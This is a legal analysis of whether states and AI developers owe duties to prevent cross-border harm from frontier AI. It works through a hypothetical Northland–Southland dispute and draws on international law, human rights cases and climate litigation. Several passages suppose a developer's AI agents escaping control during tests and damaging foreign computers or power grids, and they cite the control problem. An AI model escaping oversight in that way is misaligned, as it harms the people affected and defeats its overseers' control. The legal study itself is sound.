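Robert Quentin-Baxter, who led the International Law Commission's early work on cross-border harm, wrote in 1983 that nobody had ever intended to limit the subject to ecological questions. The Commission's 2001 articles protect people and property as well as the environment. If someone made a virus with a model's help and it killed people in Southland, the harm would not fall outside the articles just because it wasn't environmental.

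The requirement of physical harm is more of a problem. The 2001 articles cover only harm from an activity's "physical consequences", and the commentary explains that the harm must flow from a physical quality of the activity itself. In its example of a weapons store, the articles cover the danger that the explosives will blow up by accident, but not the danger that someone will use the weapons in a war. A frontier AI model does harm through what its output leads a person or a computer to do, rather than through a physical quality of its own. Even the blackout in Southland might therefore fall outside the articles.

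Coco and Dias, who proposed a patchwork of duties for hackers, argue in *‘Handle with Care’* (2024) that the Commission limited its articles for practical reasons and that the customary duty is broader. They wrote the chapter in 2021, before ChatGPT. They cite UN surveys that mention revenue lost because of a boundary, anxiety about possible nuclear damage, and the cost of relocating a population. These examples don't help Southland much, because people fear radiation and move away from it due to its physical danger, and the lost revenue comes from one judge's separate opinion in *North Sea*.

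They also cite two treaties. Members of the International Telecommunication Union must prevent electrical equipment from disrupting other members' telecommunications, and a 1936 convention requires its parties to stop broadcasts that incite war. So states can accept duties to prevent cross-border harm other than pollution. But these treaties bind only their parties, and governments would have had less need for a broadcasting treaty if a general duty had already covered propaganda.

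The most direct evidence is Costa Rica's official position that the customary duty covers non-physical harm, including harm through digital technology, such as online incitement and disinformation campaigns. This is a clear statement of *opinio juris*, but few governments have made one like it. Most governments that accept a duty to control hackers cite *Corfu Channel* instead.

If Southland replaced its first premise with the *Corfu Channel* rule, it would not have to prove physical damage. But, as in the hospital case, it would have to identify a right that the gang violated. The rule would require Northland to stop the gang once Northland knew or should have known about the attack, which is much narrower than a duty to test models before release.

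### What counts as significant?

The Commission's commentary defines significant harm as a real detrimental effect on matters such as health, industry, property or agriculture. The table applies this definition to five kinds of harm that frontier AI might cause in Southland. No international court has ruled on any of them.

| Harm in Southland | Physical? | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses a model's advice to release a deadly virus | Yes | Yes |
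| Code written by a model shuts down the power grid for a week | Partly, if people die or equipment breaks | Yes |
| AI agents lock a hospital's records | Only if patients suffer | Probably |
| AI-written lies spread before an election | No | Disputed |
| A chatbot falsely links a mayor to a bribery scandal | No | No |

The last example is real. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) recounts that an Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery case. He may have had a good case against the company, but harm to one man's reputation is too minor to support a claim between states.

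Many small harms that add up are harder to deal with. *From Compute to Coercion* describes influence campaigns, hacking and automated surveillance that gradually limit another state's choices, though no single operation looks serious. The climate opinion offers some support for counting such harms together, because greenhouse gases also cause damage in combination. But climate scientists can measure the combined effect of emissions, and nobody has a comparable way to measure the combined effect of many misleading videos.

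### How likely does the harm have to be?

The Commission's definition of risk includes a low probability of disastrous harm, so Southland doesn't have to show that a catastrophe is likely, but it does need evidence that the risk exists.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, provides some of this evidence. It notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The experts didn't think AI systems could then escape human control altogether, but they saw progress in relevant abilities, such as working without supervision. The report came out in February, and later in 2026 AI agents broke into outside computers during tests.

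This is good evidence for the second premise when the danger is misuse or a serious accident. A test that can't rule out that a model would help someone make a biological weapon doesn't prove that anyone will make one, but the prevention duty covers risks, and such a weapon could kill people in many countries. The evidence is much weaker for human extinction. Tran observes that experts dispute how likely catastrophic harm from AI is, how it would happen and when. If nobody can estimate the probability, it is difficult even to describe it as low.

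### When the user is abroad

The third premise looks easy to meet, because frontier AI developers have known headquarters and need huge data centres. Chesterman (2021) warns in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, though, that it may be impossible to link a harmful AI system to a specific jurisdiction. He is right about a program that strangers have copied and altered many times, but Southland's argument is about training the original model, and it is usually much easier to find out who did that.

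More than one state may have jurisdiction over that activity. If a Northland company trains its model in a data centre in a third country, Westland, Northland can regulate the company and Westland can regulate the data centre. Each would have to do what it reasonably could, and neither would be excused because the other could also act.

The harder question is whether harm still originates in Northland when the person who does it is somewhere else. Southland has a strong argument that it does if the gang in Southland uses the model over the internet and the model runs on the developer's servers in Northland, because part of the attack then takes place on Northland's territory. The developer can also see the requests and close the account, and Northland can require it to do so.

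The case is weaker if the developer published the model's weights and the gang ran its own copy. Tran gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the firm's liability is fairly clear, but it is legally unsettled whether the American developer is responsible too.

Southland could compare the open model to the *Alabama*, for which Britain had to pay even though the Confederates did all the damage at sea. But Britain's duty came from a treaty and concerned a customer who was already at war. Northland could answer that governments have mostly dealt with dangerous exports through specific treaties, such as those on the arms trade, and have not accepted general responsibility for what foreign buyers do. The Commission's example of the weapons store also supports Northland, because it excludes the later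 choice to use the weapons.

Southland's best reply is that the release itself happens in Northland. Northland can't recall the weights once they are public, so it has to take any precautions before release. If experts warn that people will use a model to attack power grids, it makes little sense to treat such an attack as a stranger's unforeseeable act. This is a reasonable extension of the duty, but states haven't clearly accepted it.

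If the developer loses control of its own agents during a test and they damage computers in Southland, the harm occurs without any user's involvement. This is the AI case closest to the explosion in the weapons store. Southland would still have to address the physical harm requirement, but it could easily show that the danger came from an activity in Northland.

### What can a government be said to know?

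Coco and Dias argue that a model's unpredictability doesn't excuse a state. On their view, Northland couldn't defend itself by arguing that the model's behavior was unforeseeable because even the developer didn't foresee it. It is well known that AI systems can fail in situations for which they weren't trained, so a government that allows their use is on notice. Coco and Dias also cite the Commission's commentary, under which a state is expected "to keep abreast of technological changes and scientific developments".

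That argument goes too far if it makes Northland responsible for every failure. A regulator can know that models behave unpredictably without knowing which model is about to fail or how to fix it. But general knowledge of the danger can require Northland to find out what its developers' models can do, and knowledge of a specific danger can require it to act. The preliminary check on a construction project works in the same way.

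In 2026, a government with a frontier AI developer on its territory could not easily claim that it didn't know about the general danger, because developers publish test results and many governments have supported international reports on AI risks. But the developer may be the only one that knows the specific dangers of an unreleased model. The government could still be at fault if it had never required the developer to disclose them.

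### From precaution to a duty to prevent extinction

Druzin and colleagues have a separate argument for the risk that AI causes human extinction. It is much more ambitious than Southland's, and it goes like this:

1. Experts disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, but nobody can exclude it.
2. Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty about a serious or irreversible threat is no reason to postpone preventive measures.
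3. The principle is a general principle of international law, and it is no longer limited to the environment.
4. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats to their lives, including threats from private companies.
5. Precaution is part of that obligation, so the threat need not be certain or imminent.
6. States must therefore regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

On the first step, they describe two technical problems. The control problem is that people may be unable to stop a system more intelligent than they are. The alignment problem is the difficulty of making a system pursue the goals its makers intended. They fear that humanity would get only one chance to solve these problems, since a system that had escaped control might prevent any correction. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as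 bad as nuclear war this century. The survey is evidence of what experts believed a few years ago, not of how large the risk is, but the argument requires only a serious possibility of catastrophe.

Druzin and colleagues take the precautionary principle from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992 and which applies the principle to "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment. Treaties on climate, the oceans and biodiversity contain similar language, and others extend it to chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. Druzin and colleagues argue that environmental law was originally meant to protect human life, so applying the principle to dangerous AI is a small step. They compare those who warn about AI to the small island states that demanded action on climate change before the science was settled. In 1991 Vanuatu's ambassador told climate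 negotiators that if they waited for proof, "the proof, we fear, will kill us".

### Is precaution really a general principle of law?

The precautionary principle's legal status is the weakest part of the argument. In 1998 the World Trade Organization (WTO) Appellate Body said that outside environmental law the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation". A WTO panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general principle or as custom. Arie Trouwborst, a scholar who supports a strong version of the principle, wrote in 2007 that in general international law it applies only to the environment.

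Druzin and colleagues acknowledge these views and answer them with later developments and other scholars' opinions. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber saw a "trend" towards making precaution part of customary law. EU judges treat precaution as a general principle of EU law that also covers health and consumer safety. But a trend towards customary law does not establish a customary rule, and the EU judges were interpreting the EU's own treaties.

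The argument also has to satisfy the Commission's 2026 conclusions on general principles. If the principle comes from national laws, establishing it requires comparing legal systems around the world, but Druzin and colleagues rely mainly on environmental treaties, EU cases and scholarship. If it arose within international law, it has to be intrinsic to the international legal system. The sovereign equality of states fits that description much better than a rule about scientific uncertainty does.

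Even lawyers who accept the precautionary principle disagree about what it does. James Crawford, then a judge on the International Court of Justice, wrote in 2019 that it could be read as justifying regulation when the evidence is unclear. On this reading, Northland may restrict an AI model without waiting for proof, but it doesn't have to. The principle would also help it defend the restriction against a trade complaint. On the strictest reading, developers would have to prove that their products are safe. Druzin and colleagues admit that this version lacks enough international support, though they find it logical for AI because developers hold most of the information. In *Pulp Mills*, the Court refused to read a precautionary approach as reversing the burden of proof.

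A more modest version, in which precaution only helps to define how careful a state must be, would avoid most of these problems. Nobody would have to prove that precaution is a general principle of law. The Seabed Disputes Chamber treated precaution as part of due diligence, and said that a state must act where there are "plausible indications of potential risks" even if the evidence is incomplete. In its 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice used precaution as a guide to interpreting other rules. But this version only applies where a duty already exists, so Southland would still have to show that the prevention duty covers the harm.

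### The right to life

The right to life appears in the main human rights treaties, and Druzin and colleagues also consider it customary law. States must not take life arbitrarily, and they must protect people from other threats to their lives, whether or not a human directs them. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated the right to life by failing to protect a town from mudslides, so a government could hardly object that nobody was controlling the AI.

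A state's duty to protect people also depends on how certain the danger is. When the police fail to protect someone from a killer, the European Court of Human Rights asks whether they knew or should have known of a "real and immediate risk" to that person. An unproven risk of extinction would fail that test. Druzin and colleagues argue that the test was designed for individual victims and that a broader one applies to dangers to society. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, requires states to deal with "reasonably foreseeable threats" and has endorsed a precautionary approach to environmental damage. In a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia, the Committee considered threats from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead.

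The cases support a duty to regulate frontier AI less well than the UN Human Rights Committee's general statements do. The Committee found no violation of the right to life in the Torres Strait Islanders' case, partly because Australia still had time to protect them. The European Court of Human Rights has also applied the right to dangerous activities such as a waste site in Istanbul, but there a methane explosion had already killed 39 people. The danger was well understood and its location known, and experts had warned the authorities about it two years before the explosion.

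The best precedent offered for such a duty is Tătar v. Romania, a 2009 case about cyanide at a gold mine. The European Court of Human Rights cited the precautionary principle and held that Romania had failed to assess the risks properly or inform the public. The family that sued won even though they couldn't prove that the cyanide had made their son's asthma worse. The case is an imperfect precedent for AI because it concerned private and family life rather than the right to life, and because the danger of cyanide is undisputed. But it shows that a state can violate human rights by failing to assess an uncertain risk.

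Another objection is that human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's own jurisdiction. Druzin and colleagues reply with a 2017 opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which said that states can be responsible for serious environmental damage that activities in their territory cause to people abroad. They think the same "clearly" applies to AI. This is less clear than they suggest, because in 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to let six young Portuguese people sue more than thirty other countries over their greenhouse gas emissions. The court held that control over the source of the emissions did not bring the claimants within those countries' jurisdiction.

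The two leading home states, the United States and China, are also hard to bind through human rights treaties. The United States has joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights but has long maintained that the Covenant doesn't apply abroad, and it has not ratified the American Convention on Human Rights. China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it. A customary right to life would bind both states, but a lawyer would have to prove separately that it protects foreigners in their own countries.

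This objection matters less for extinction than for smaller disasters. If AI killed everyone, it would kill Northland's own people, whom Northland clearly has a duty to protect, so a Northlander could make the argument without mentioning foreigners. The objection would apply fully to a power cut that killed people only in Southland.

### What if precaution costs too much?

Critics of AI regulation say that AI's benefits are certain and the danger of extinction is speculative. The legal scholar John McGinnis would therefore postpone rules aimed at preventing extinction until regulators know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, writing for an American technology think tank, warn that precaution would slow economic growth and social progress. Cass Sunstein argues more broadly in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle can forbid every option, because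 doing nothing is also risky.

Druzin and colleagues have a good answer to those who rely on Sunstein, which is that Sunstein himself accepts a large margin of safety where a catastrophe is possible and nobody can assign probabilities to it. He calls this an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle". They add that the Rio Declaration requires measures to be "cost-effective", which means choosing the cheapest way to achieve a given level of safety. It doesn't require a government to show that the benefits of safety exceed the costs.

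This still leaves open how much safety to aim for. Any loss looks small beside human extinction, so the argument could justify almost any restriction, including a ban on research that might cure fatal diseases. The right to life doesn't settle this, because states also have to protect people from disease, and UNESCO has encouraged them to use AI for that purpose. The argument works much better for measures such as safety tests, which reduce the risk while keeping most of the benefits.

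Druzin and colleagues also recognise that companies and countries are in a race where each loses ground by slowing down alone. They see this as a reason for shared international rules. It also gives Northland reason to doubt that strict domestic rules would make anyone safer if development moved to Westland. Northland could fairly raise this doubt against an expensive restriction, but not to excuse failing to test models or warn its neighbours.

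### What would Northland have to do?

Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation open. They quote the European Court's general formula for dangerous activities, under which a state must regulate the "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision" of such activities. The state must also investigate deaths, hold those at fault accountable and provide redress.

Risk assessment is the easiest requirement to deduce, because a state can't take reasonable measures against a danger it has never examined. Northland could test models itself, appoint independent evaluators, or make developers run the tests and check their results. Coco and Dias want assessments to continue from design through to use, and to cover training data, possible errors and behaviour in unexpected situations. They also suggest that if nobody can explain a system's decisions, states should avoid machine learning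 and perhaps go back to older programs that follow written rules. The prevention duty doesn't go that far. Following this suggestion would rule out frontier AI altogether, since every frontier model uses machine learning and nobody can fully explain one.

Northland would also need binding rules and some way to enforce them. The Seabed Disputes Chamber held that a contract with a mining company was not enough, and a promise from an AI developer is weaker than a contract. If Northland only invited developers to submit models for review, as the US president's June 2026 order does, the most careless company could decline. A duty to require licences is harder to deduce. The Commission's 2001 articles would require prior authorisation for any activity they cover, but Northland could argue that it takes just as much care by using regular inspections and heavy penalties.

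Northland could direct some of its rules at the companies that rent out computing power instead of at developers. *From Compute to Coercion* proposes that states carry out their due diligence this way. States could require these companies to identify their customers, keep records, report certain high-risk activity and sometimes cut off access. The rules would be stricter where the possible harm was more severe or the provider had more control over the customer. This would be useful for Westland, which hosts the data centre but not the developer. It would do little about a model that is small enough to run on someone's own computers and whose weights are already public.

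The most specific duty that Southland could hope to establish is a duty on Northland to warn other states. Albania had to warn ships about the mines, and the 2001 articles require a state to notify others of an emergency without delay. If Northland learns that a developer's agents have escaped and are attacking power companies abroad, it has no good reason to keep quiet. To give that warning, it would probably need a law requiring developers to report such incidents quickly. But the duty to warn doesn't entitle Southland to the model's weights or to a monthly safety report.

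Northland would have to stop a release only in an extreme case, such as when there is strong evidence that a model would help people cause mass deaths and that no safeguard would work. Druzin and colleagues would go further and keep AI products off the market until people fully understand their possible harms, a condition no frontier model could meet today.

Each government can decide the rest, including which models to cover, which agency supervises them, how long the tests last and whether developers may publish their weights. Two careful governments could choose differently. Even good tests will miss some dangerous behaviour because, as Tran points out, some of it appears only after people start using a model. If a careful Northland missed the danger to the power grid, the people harmed in Southland would have to seek compensation from the developer.

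## Can a duty on states bind a private AI developer?

Suppose an international court rules that Northland broke the prevention duty by letting its developer release an untested model. A dairy in Southland lost a week's milk when the gang used that model to shut down the power grid. The dairy sues the developer and cites the ruling. The developer will correctly reply that the prevention duty binds only states.

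International law binds private people in some cases. Someone who takes part in genocide commits an international crime, whether or not they work for a government. But the prevention duty requires governments to use powers that only governments have, such as passing laws, granting licences and sending inspectors, so a company can't breach it. *From Compute to Coercion*, which argues that states should regulate the companies that rent out computing power, accepts that those companies have no general due diligence obligation under international law.

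Reforming the international rule wouldn't necessarily help the dairy either. Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2021), in *Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law*, proposes using due diligence as a general test of when a state is responsible for private conduct. That might give Southland a better claim against Northland, but the dairy would still need national law to bring a claim against the developer.

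### When the home state passes a law

Northland can carry out its duty by passing a statute that requires developers to test their models. The statute then binds the developer. If Northland passes nothing, the dairy can't sue the developer for breaking a law that Northland should have passed.

If there is a statute, the dairy has to show that it covers this developer, that it protects people abroad, and that a private person can sue under it. The claim will often fail on the last point, because some AI statutes leave enforcement to public officials. The dairy might still use a breach of the statute as evidence of carelessness in a negligence claim.

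France has a broader law that doesn't mention AI. Since 2017, French companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide have had to publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious harm to human rights, health, safety and the environment, including harm from their operations abroad. People with a legitimate interest can ask a court to enforce this duty, and a victim can claim damages under the ordinary rules on fault. Mistral, the best-known French AI developer, probably has too few employees to be covered.

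On 25 June 2026, in a case under this law, a Paris court ruled that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions from its customers' use of its oil and gas, according to Sarliève's *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?* (2026). The company had argued that it had no influence over those emissions and that an obligation would achieve nothing. The court rejected both arguments, according to the campaign group Milieudefensie's account in Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Shell hanteert afleidingsstrategie in cassatie Klimaatzaak*.

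An AI developer might also argue that it can't control its customers. TotalEnergies knows that its customers will burn the fuel it sells, whereas hardly anyone uses a general-purpose AI model to attack a power grid. The dairy would therefore need evidence that the developer should have foreseen this misuse and could have made it harder.

### Slavery at a Canadian company's mine

In some countries, customary international law is part of national law even without a statute. The leading case on whether companies can be liable under it is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Nevsun Resources Ltd. v. Araya* (2020).

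Three Eritrean workers said that their country's military service had forced them to work indefinitely at a mine owned by Nevsun, a Canadian company. They sued Nevsun in British Columbia for violating customary international law's bans on slavery, forced labour, crimes against humanity, and cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. They also brought ordinary claims, such as battery and negligence. Nevsun asked the courts to throw out the customary law claims before trial, arguing that those claims had no reasonable prospect of success.

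Five of the nine judges let the claims continue. Justice Rosalie Abella reasoned that customary law automatically becomes part of Canadian common law unless legislation conflicts with it. She found that human rights norms now routinely apply to private actors and saw no reason in principle to exclude companies. She relied partly on the American scholar Harold Koh, who argues that states and individuals act through companies and shouldn't be able to escape liability by setting one up.

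The majority held only that Nevsun had not shown it was "plain and obvious" that the claims would fail, which was the test at that stage. The other four judges would have thrown out the customary law claims. The parties settled later that year, so no Canadian court decided whether Nevsun had violated customary law.

The dairy would find *Nevsun* difficult to use as a precedent. It would first have to prove that the prevention duty covers frontier AI, which is doubtful even in a claim between states. It would then face Abella's warning that some customary rules have a "strictly interstate character". The prevention duty probably has that character, because it concerns how states use their authority. Abella said that in such a case the court would have to ask whether the common law should evolve to extend the rule to companies.

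The dairy could point out that judges develop the common law to keep up with changes in society, and that private companies now control a technology that can harm people in many countries. But Koh's argument doesn't justify applying the prevention duty to a developer, which would turn a duty to supervise others into a duty to be careful oneself. The ban on slavery is different because anyone can break it, so applying it to a company doesn't change what it forbids.

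The majority also thought that violations as grave as slavery called for a stronger response than ordinary civil claims for wrongs such as battery and negligence. This reasoning doesn't help the dairy much, because negligence law already compensates people harmed by carelessness. A Canadian judge would probably tell the dairy to rely on its negligence claim.

### The United States closes the door

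The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 once seemed to offer foreigners a similar route in American courts. It gives federal courts jurisdiction over a foreigner's claim for a tort "committed in violation of the law of nations". Hardly anyone used it until 1980, when an appeals court let foreign plaintiffs sue a foreigner over torture.

In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that the Alien Tort Statute did not create any claims, but that judges might occasionally do so. The claimant had to show that nations accepted the international norm and that its content was definite, and the judge had to find it prudent to act when Congress hadn't. The Court later ruled out claims about violations outside the United States, and then claims against foreign companies, and it never found a case that passed the *Sosa* test.

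On 23 June 2026, six justices of the US Supreme Court held in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026) that courts may not create new claims under the Alien Tort Statute for violations of international norms. The plaintiffs, followers of the religious movement Falun Gong, alleged that Cisco had built surveillance technology that helped the Chinese government find and persecute them. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that creating claims is a job for Congress and that judges who do so interfere with foreign policy. Three weeks later, CACI (2026), a military contractor, cited the decision when it asked an appeals court to vacate a judgment against it.

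The dairy therefore can't use the Alien Tort Statute unless Congress creates a suitable claim. It would probably have lost under *Sosa* as well, because governments still disagree about whether the prevention duty covers digital harm, let alone what it requires of AI developers.

*Cisco* resembles an AI misuse case, since a technology company supplied a tool that someone else allegedly used to hurt people. But the justices ruled on what judges have the power to do, not on how careful a technology company must be. The decision also doesn't stop a foreigner from bringing an ordinary negligence claim in an American court, because that claim rests on the law of an American state or another country rather than on an international norm.

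### How a duty on the Dutch state reached Shell

Dutch law offers a less direct route. Article 6:162 of the Civil Code makes it unlawful to act against "what is generally accepted according to unwritten law" (translation quoted in Kampourakis, *The Power of Open Norms*, 2021). The article does not specify what is generally accepted, so judges have to work it out. Taylor Wessing's *Will the judgment of the Court of Appeal mark a pivotal shift* (2024) lists legislation, general legal principles, fundamental rights, earlier cases and expert reports among the materials judges can use.

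In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court held, in a case brought by the Urgenda foundation, that human rights required the Dutch state to protect its residents from dangerous climate change. Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, then used this reasoning against Shell. The Hague District Court (2021) ordered Shell to cut its group's carbon dioxide emissions by a net 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. The court accepted that the claimants couldn't invoke human rights treaties directly against a company. But it took those rights into account when deciding what Article 6:162 required, as Clifford Chance's *Climate Change, Human Rights and Corporate Duties* (2021) explains.

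The Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order on 12 November 2024. It did not reject all of the lower court's reasoning:

| Question | District Court, 2021 | Court of Appeal, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Can human rights affect what a company owes others? | Yes, through the standard of care | Yes, through the standard of care |
| Does Shell have a duty to limit its emissions? | Yes | Yes |
| By how much? | Net 45% by 2030 | The court set no percentage |
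| Does the order cover emissions from customers' use of Shell's products? | Yes | There is no order |

The duty under Article 6:162 to help limit global warming survived the appeal. Lexxion's *Climate Litigation Brief #4/2024* (2024) says the duty falls on all companies, and especially on those like Shell whose products have contributed to climate change. The Court of Appeal refused to order the 45% cut Milieudefensie wanted, or the 35% or 25% cuts it had requested as alternatives. The court found too little scientific agreement on a percentage for a single company. It also accepted that if Shell sold less fuel, other suppliers might sell more, according to Manifest's *Shell Faces Renewed Legal Pressure Over Future Oil and Gas Investment* (2026). The court noted that continued investment in new oil and gas projects could raise questions under the duty, and Milieudefensie has since started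 a second case to stop those projects.

Shell (2026) describes the result as a complete rejection of the claims, while Milieudefensie (2026) says the court confirmed that Shell has a duty to reduce its emissions. Both descriptions are correct. The duty is useful to future claimants, but Shell has not yet had to do anything because of it.

The Dutch Supreme Court heard Milieudefensie's appeal on 22 May 2026. Milieudefensie's lawyer, Roger Cox, argues that if scientists support different percentages, the judges should treat these as a reasonable range and choose a figure within it, according to Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Milieudefensie en Shell treffen elkaar bij Hoge Raad voor zitting Klimaatzaak*. The courts did this in the Urgenda case. Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* expects a judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027, so the status of the surviving duty could still change.

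### Could the same reasoning reach an AI developer?

The Dutch standard of care applies to everyone in society, as Loyens & Loeff's *Case analysis* points out, so a claimant could use it against an AI developer. She would have to persuade a Dutch court to hear the case, identify international norms that show what careful developers do, and prove that this developer fell short.

Human rights would help some of Southland's victims more than others. If a patient died when a hospital lost power, his family could rely on the right to life, but the dairy's spoiled milk has little to do with any human right.

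Neither victim can rely on a ruling like *Urgenda*, because no court has yet held that the right to life requires a state to regulate frontier AI. The claimant would have to make the whole argument herself. She could cite voluntary texts, such as the Bletchley Declaration or the developers' own safety commitments, but they are much less detailed than the climate science in the Shell case. Even with that science, the Court of Appeal didn't accept any specific percentage for Shell's emissions cuts.

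The choice of law also differs. EU rules let victims of environmental damage choose the law of the country where the damaging event took place, and the District Court treated Shell's decisions in the Netherlands as that event. For most other damage, EU courts apply the law of the country where the damage occurred. A Dutch judge hearing the dairy's claim would therefore normally apply Southland's law, which might have nothing like Article 6:162. The 2021 judgment also concerned the human rights of Dutch residents, so it only weakly supports a duty to protect people in Southland.

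In two respects, though, Southland's victims have an easier case than Milieudefensie did. They want compensation for a disaster that has already happened, so the judge only has to find that this developer skipped a test any careful developer would have run, and doesn't have to decide how much safety every developer should provide by 2030. The argument about other suppliers is also weaker when the developer's own agents caused the damage, since a rival's existence doesn't explain why those agents escaped. That argument is stronger if a gang misused the developer's model and could have used a competitor's instead.

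### A farmer in Peru and a power company in Germany

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, brought a cross-border climate claim that did not depend on a duty under international law. He owns a house in Huaraz, below a glacial lake that has grown as the ice melts. In 2015 he went to court in Germany to sue RWE, a German power company with no plants in Peru. He estimated that RWE had produced 0.47% of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions, and asked it to pay that share of the cost of flood protection, or about €17,000.

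Lliuya's claim relied on section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which lets an owner demand that someone stop interfering with her property without having to prove carelessness. On 28 May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamm held that a large emitter could in principle be liable under it, even to someone on another continent. But Lliuya lost, because the court found only about a 1% chance that a flood would reach his house in the next 30 years. The judges didn't allow a further appeal.

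Lliuya came closer than Milieudefensie to establishing a duty to a particular person abroad. He could rely on an old property rule, whereas Milieudefensie needed the court to work out what society expects of oil companies.

The German route has different weaknesses for someone harmed by AI. Section 1004 mainly serves to stop or prevent interference, so the dairy would need another rule to claim for milk it has already lost. A hospital that feared another attack could use the section if it proved a concrete danger to its own property. Some German courts have treated deleting data from a disk as damage to the disk, but that doesn't clearly help a customer whose data was on a rented server.

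The judgment also shows why it is hard to sue over a catastrophe before it happens. The International Law Commission's articles on prevention, which apply between states, cover a small chance of disaster. But Lliuya had to show a serious enough danger to his own house, and a 1% chance over 30 years was too low. Someone who feared that an AI system might cause mass deaths would probably find it even harder to prove a concrete danger to her own property.

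The climate evidence also had an important advantage, because scientists can estimate a power company's share of global emissions and physics links those emissions to melting ice. Nobody can calculate a developer's share of AI risk. If investigators trace an attack to one model, the link may be easier to prove than RWE's, but the developer can still argue that the gang's decision to attack was the real cause.

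### Guiding principles and a narrower directive

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are the main international text on what companies should do about human rights. They distinguish a state's duty to protect human rights from a company's responsibility to respect them. A company should look for ways it might harm people's rights, act on what it finds, check whether its measures work, and report on them. If it causes or contributes to harm, it should help put it right.

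Lawyers call this process human rights due diligence, which is easy to confuse with the due diligence that states owe one another. The Principles aren't binding on companies and expressly create no new obligations under international law, so a claimant can't sue a developer just for ignoring them.

But the District Court in the Shell case used the Principles to interpret Article 6:162, and held that it didn't matter whether Shell had committed to them. It reasoned in part that the European Commission had expected European companies to follow them since 2011, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *Friends of the Earth Netherlands v Royal Dutch Shell*. A Southland patient could make a similar argument, since the Principles cover every industry. She would have to show that testing the model was part of the process they describe, and that skipping it contributed to her injury. However,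 the Principles describe that process only in general terms, and don't specify which dangerous abilities to test for or when a model is too dangerous to release.

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 turned parts of this process into law. A directive binds member states, which must then pass laws that bind companies. In December 2025, the EU agreed to narrow this directive considerably. As amended, it covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion in annual turnover, and foreign companies with over €1.5 billion in annual turnover within the EU. Covered companies don't have to comply until July 2029. Google is easily large enough to be covered, but a younger developer with fewer European customers might not be.

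The directive requires these companies to prevent certain harms to human rights and the environment in their own operations, their subsidiaries and much of their supply chain. Those harms could include an accident during a developer's own tests if it endangered lives. The directive applies less well to misuse, because it covers companies that distribute a product for the developer but not what customers do with it. The gang that attacked Southland's grid was at most a customer. The TotalEnergies ruling is a poor guide to the directive for the same reason, since it concerned customers' emissions under French law.

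The original directive would have required every member state to let victims claim damages from companies that carelessly or deliberately broke its main rules. Member states would have had to apply that right even when foreign law otherwise governed the claim, which would have especially helped someone injured in Southland. The amendments removed both requirements. National regulators can still fine a company that breaks the rules, but a patient in Southland can recover damages only if the national law that applies to her claim makes the developer liable.

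## How do national courts recognise a new duty of care, and do AI developers owe one?

In England, Kenya, the United States and other common law countries, judges made most of negligence law case by case. No statute lists everyone who owes a duty of care, so when someone sues over a new kind of harm, the judge has to work out from older cases whether the defendant owed them a duty.

Judges recognise a new duty of care by combining induction and deduction, much as lawyers do when they identify customary international law. But judges don't have to show that anyone already accepted the duty, because the higher courts have authority to extend the common law. Missing evidence of earlier acceptance therefore weakens a negligence claim less than it would a claim between states.

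### A snail in a bottle

In August 1928 May Donoghue drank some ginger beer that a friend had bought for her in a café in Paisley, Scotland. She said that a decomposed snail came out of the opaque bottle and that she fell ill. Because her friend had paid, she had no contract with the café. She also had none with David Stevenson, who had made the drink. Earlier courts had mostly refused to let people sue a manufacturer without a contract, except over things that judges considered dangerous in themselves, such as loaded guns.

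The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for Donoghue by three to two in *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932). Lord Atkin reasoned that there had to be "some general conception of relations giving rise to a duty of care", and that the decided cases were instances of it. He held that people must take reasonable care not to injure their neighbours, meaning anyone so directly affected by an act that a reasonable person would have them in mind. A manufacturer who seals a drink in an opaque bottle should have the drinker in mind, since nobody can inspect the drink before it reaches them.

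Lord Buckmaster, dissenting, read the same cases as setting a general rule against such claims, with a few narrow exceptions. If the law took one step beyond them, he asked, "why not fifty?" Courts have since recognised duties in many more situations, but they have never imposed one for every foreseeable loss.

### Lord Diplock's method

Lord Diplock gave the clearest description of how judges recognise a new duty of care in *Home Office v. Dorset Yacht* (1970). Seven boys from a borstal, a prison for young offenders, were working on an island in Poole Harbour under three officers. The yacht company sued the Home Office, the ministry responsible for the officers, alleging that the officers went to bed and that the boys escaped, took a boat and damaged the company's yacht.

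Lord Diplock's method has three steps:

1. The judge collects the cases in which courts found a duty and lists the characteristics they share, which Lord Diplock called A, B, C and D.
2. She turns the list into a rule that a duty exists whenever all of those characteristics are present.
3. She compares the new case with the rule. If a characteristic is missing, she decides whether the law should do without it or define it more broadly.

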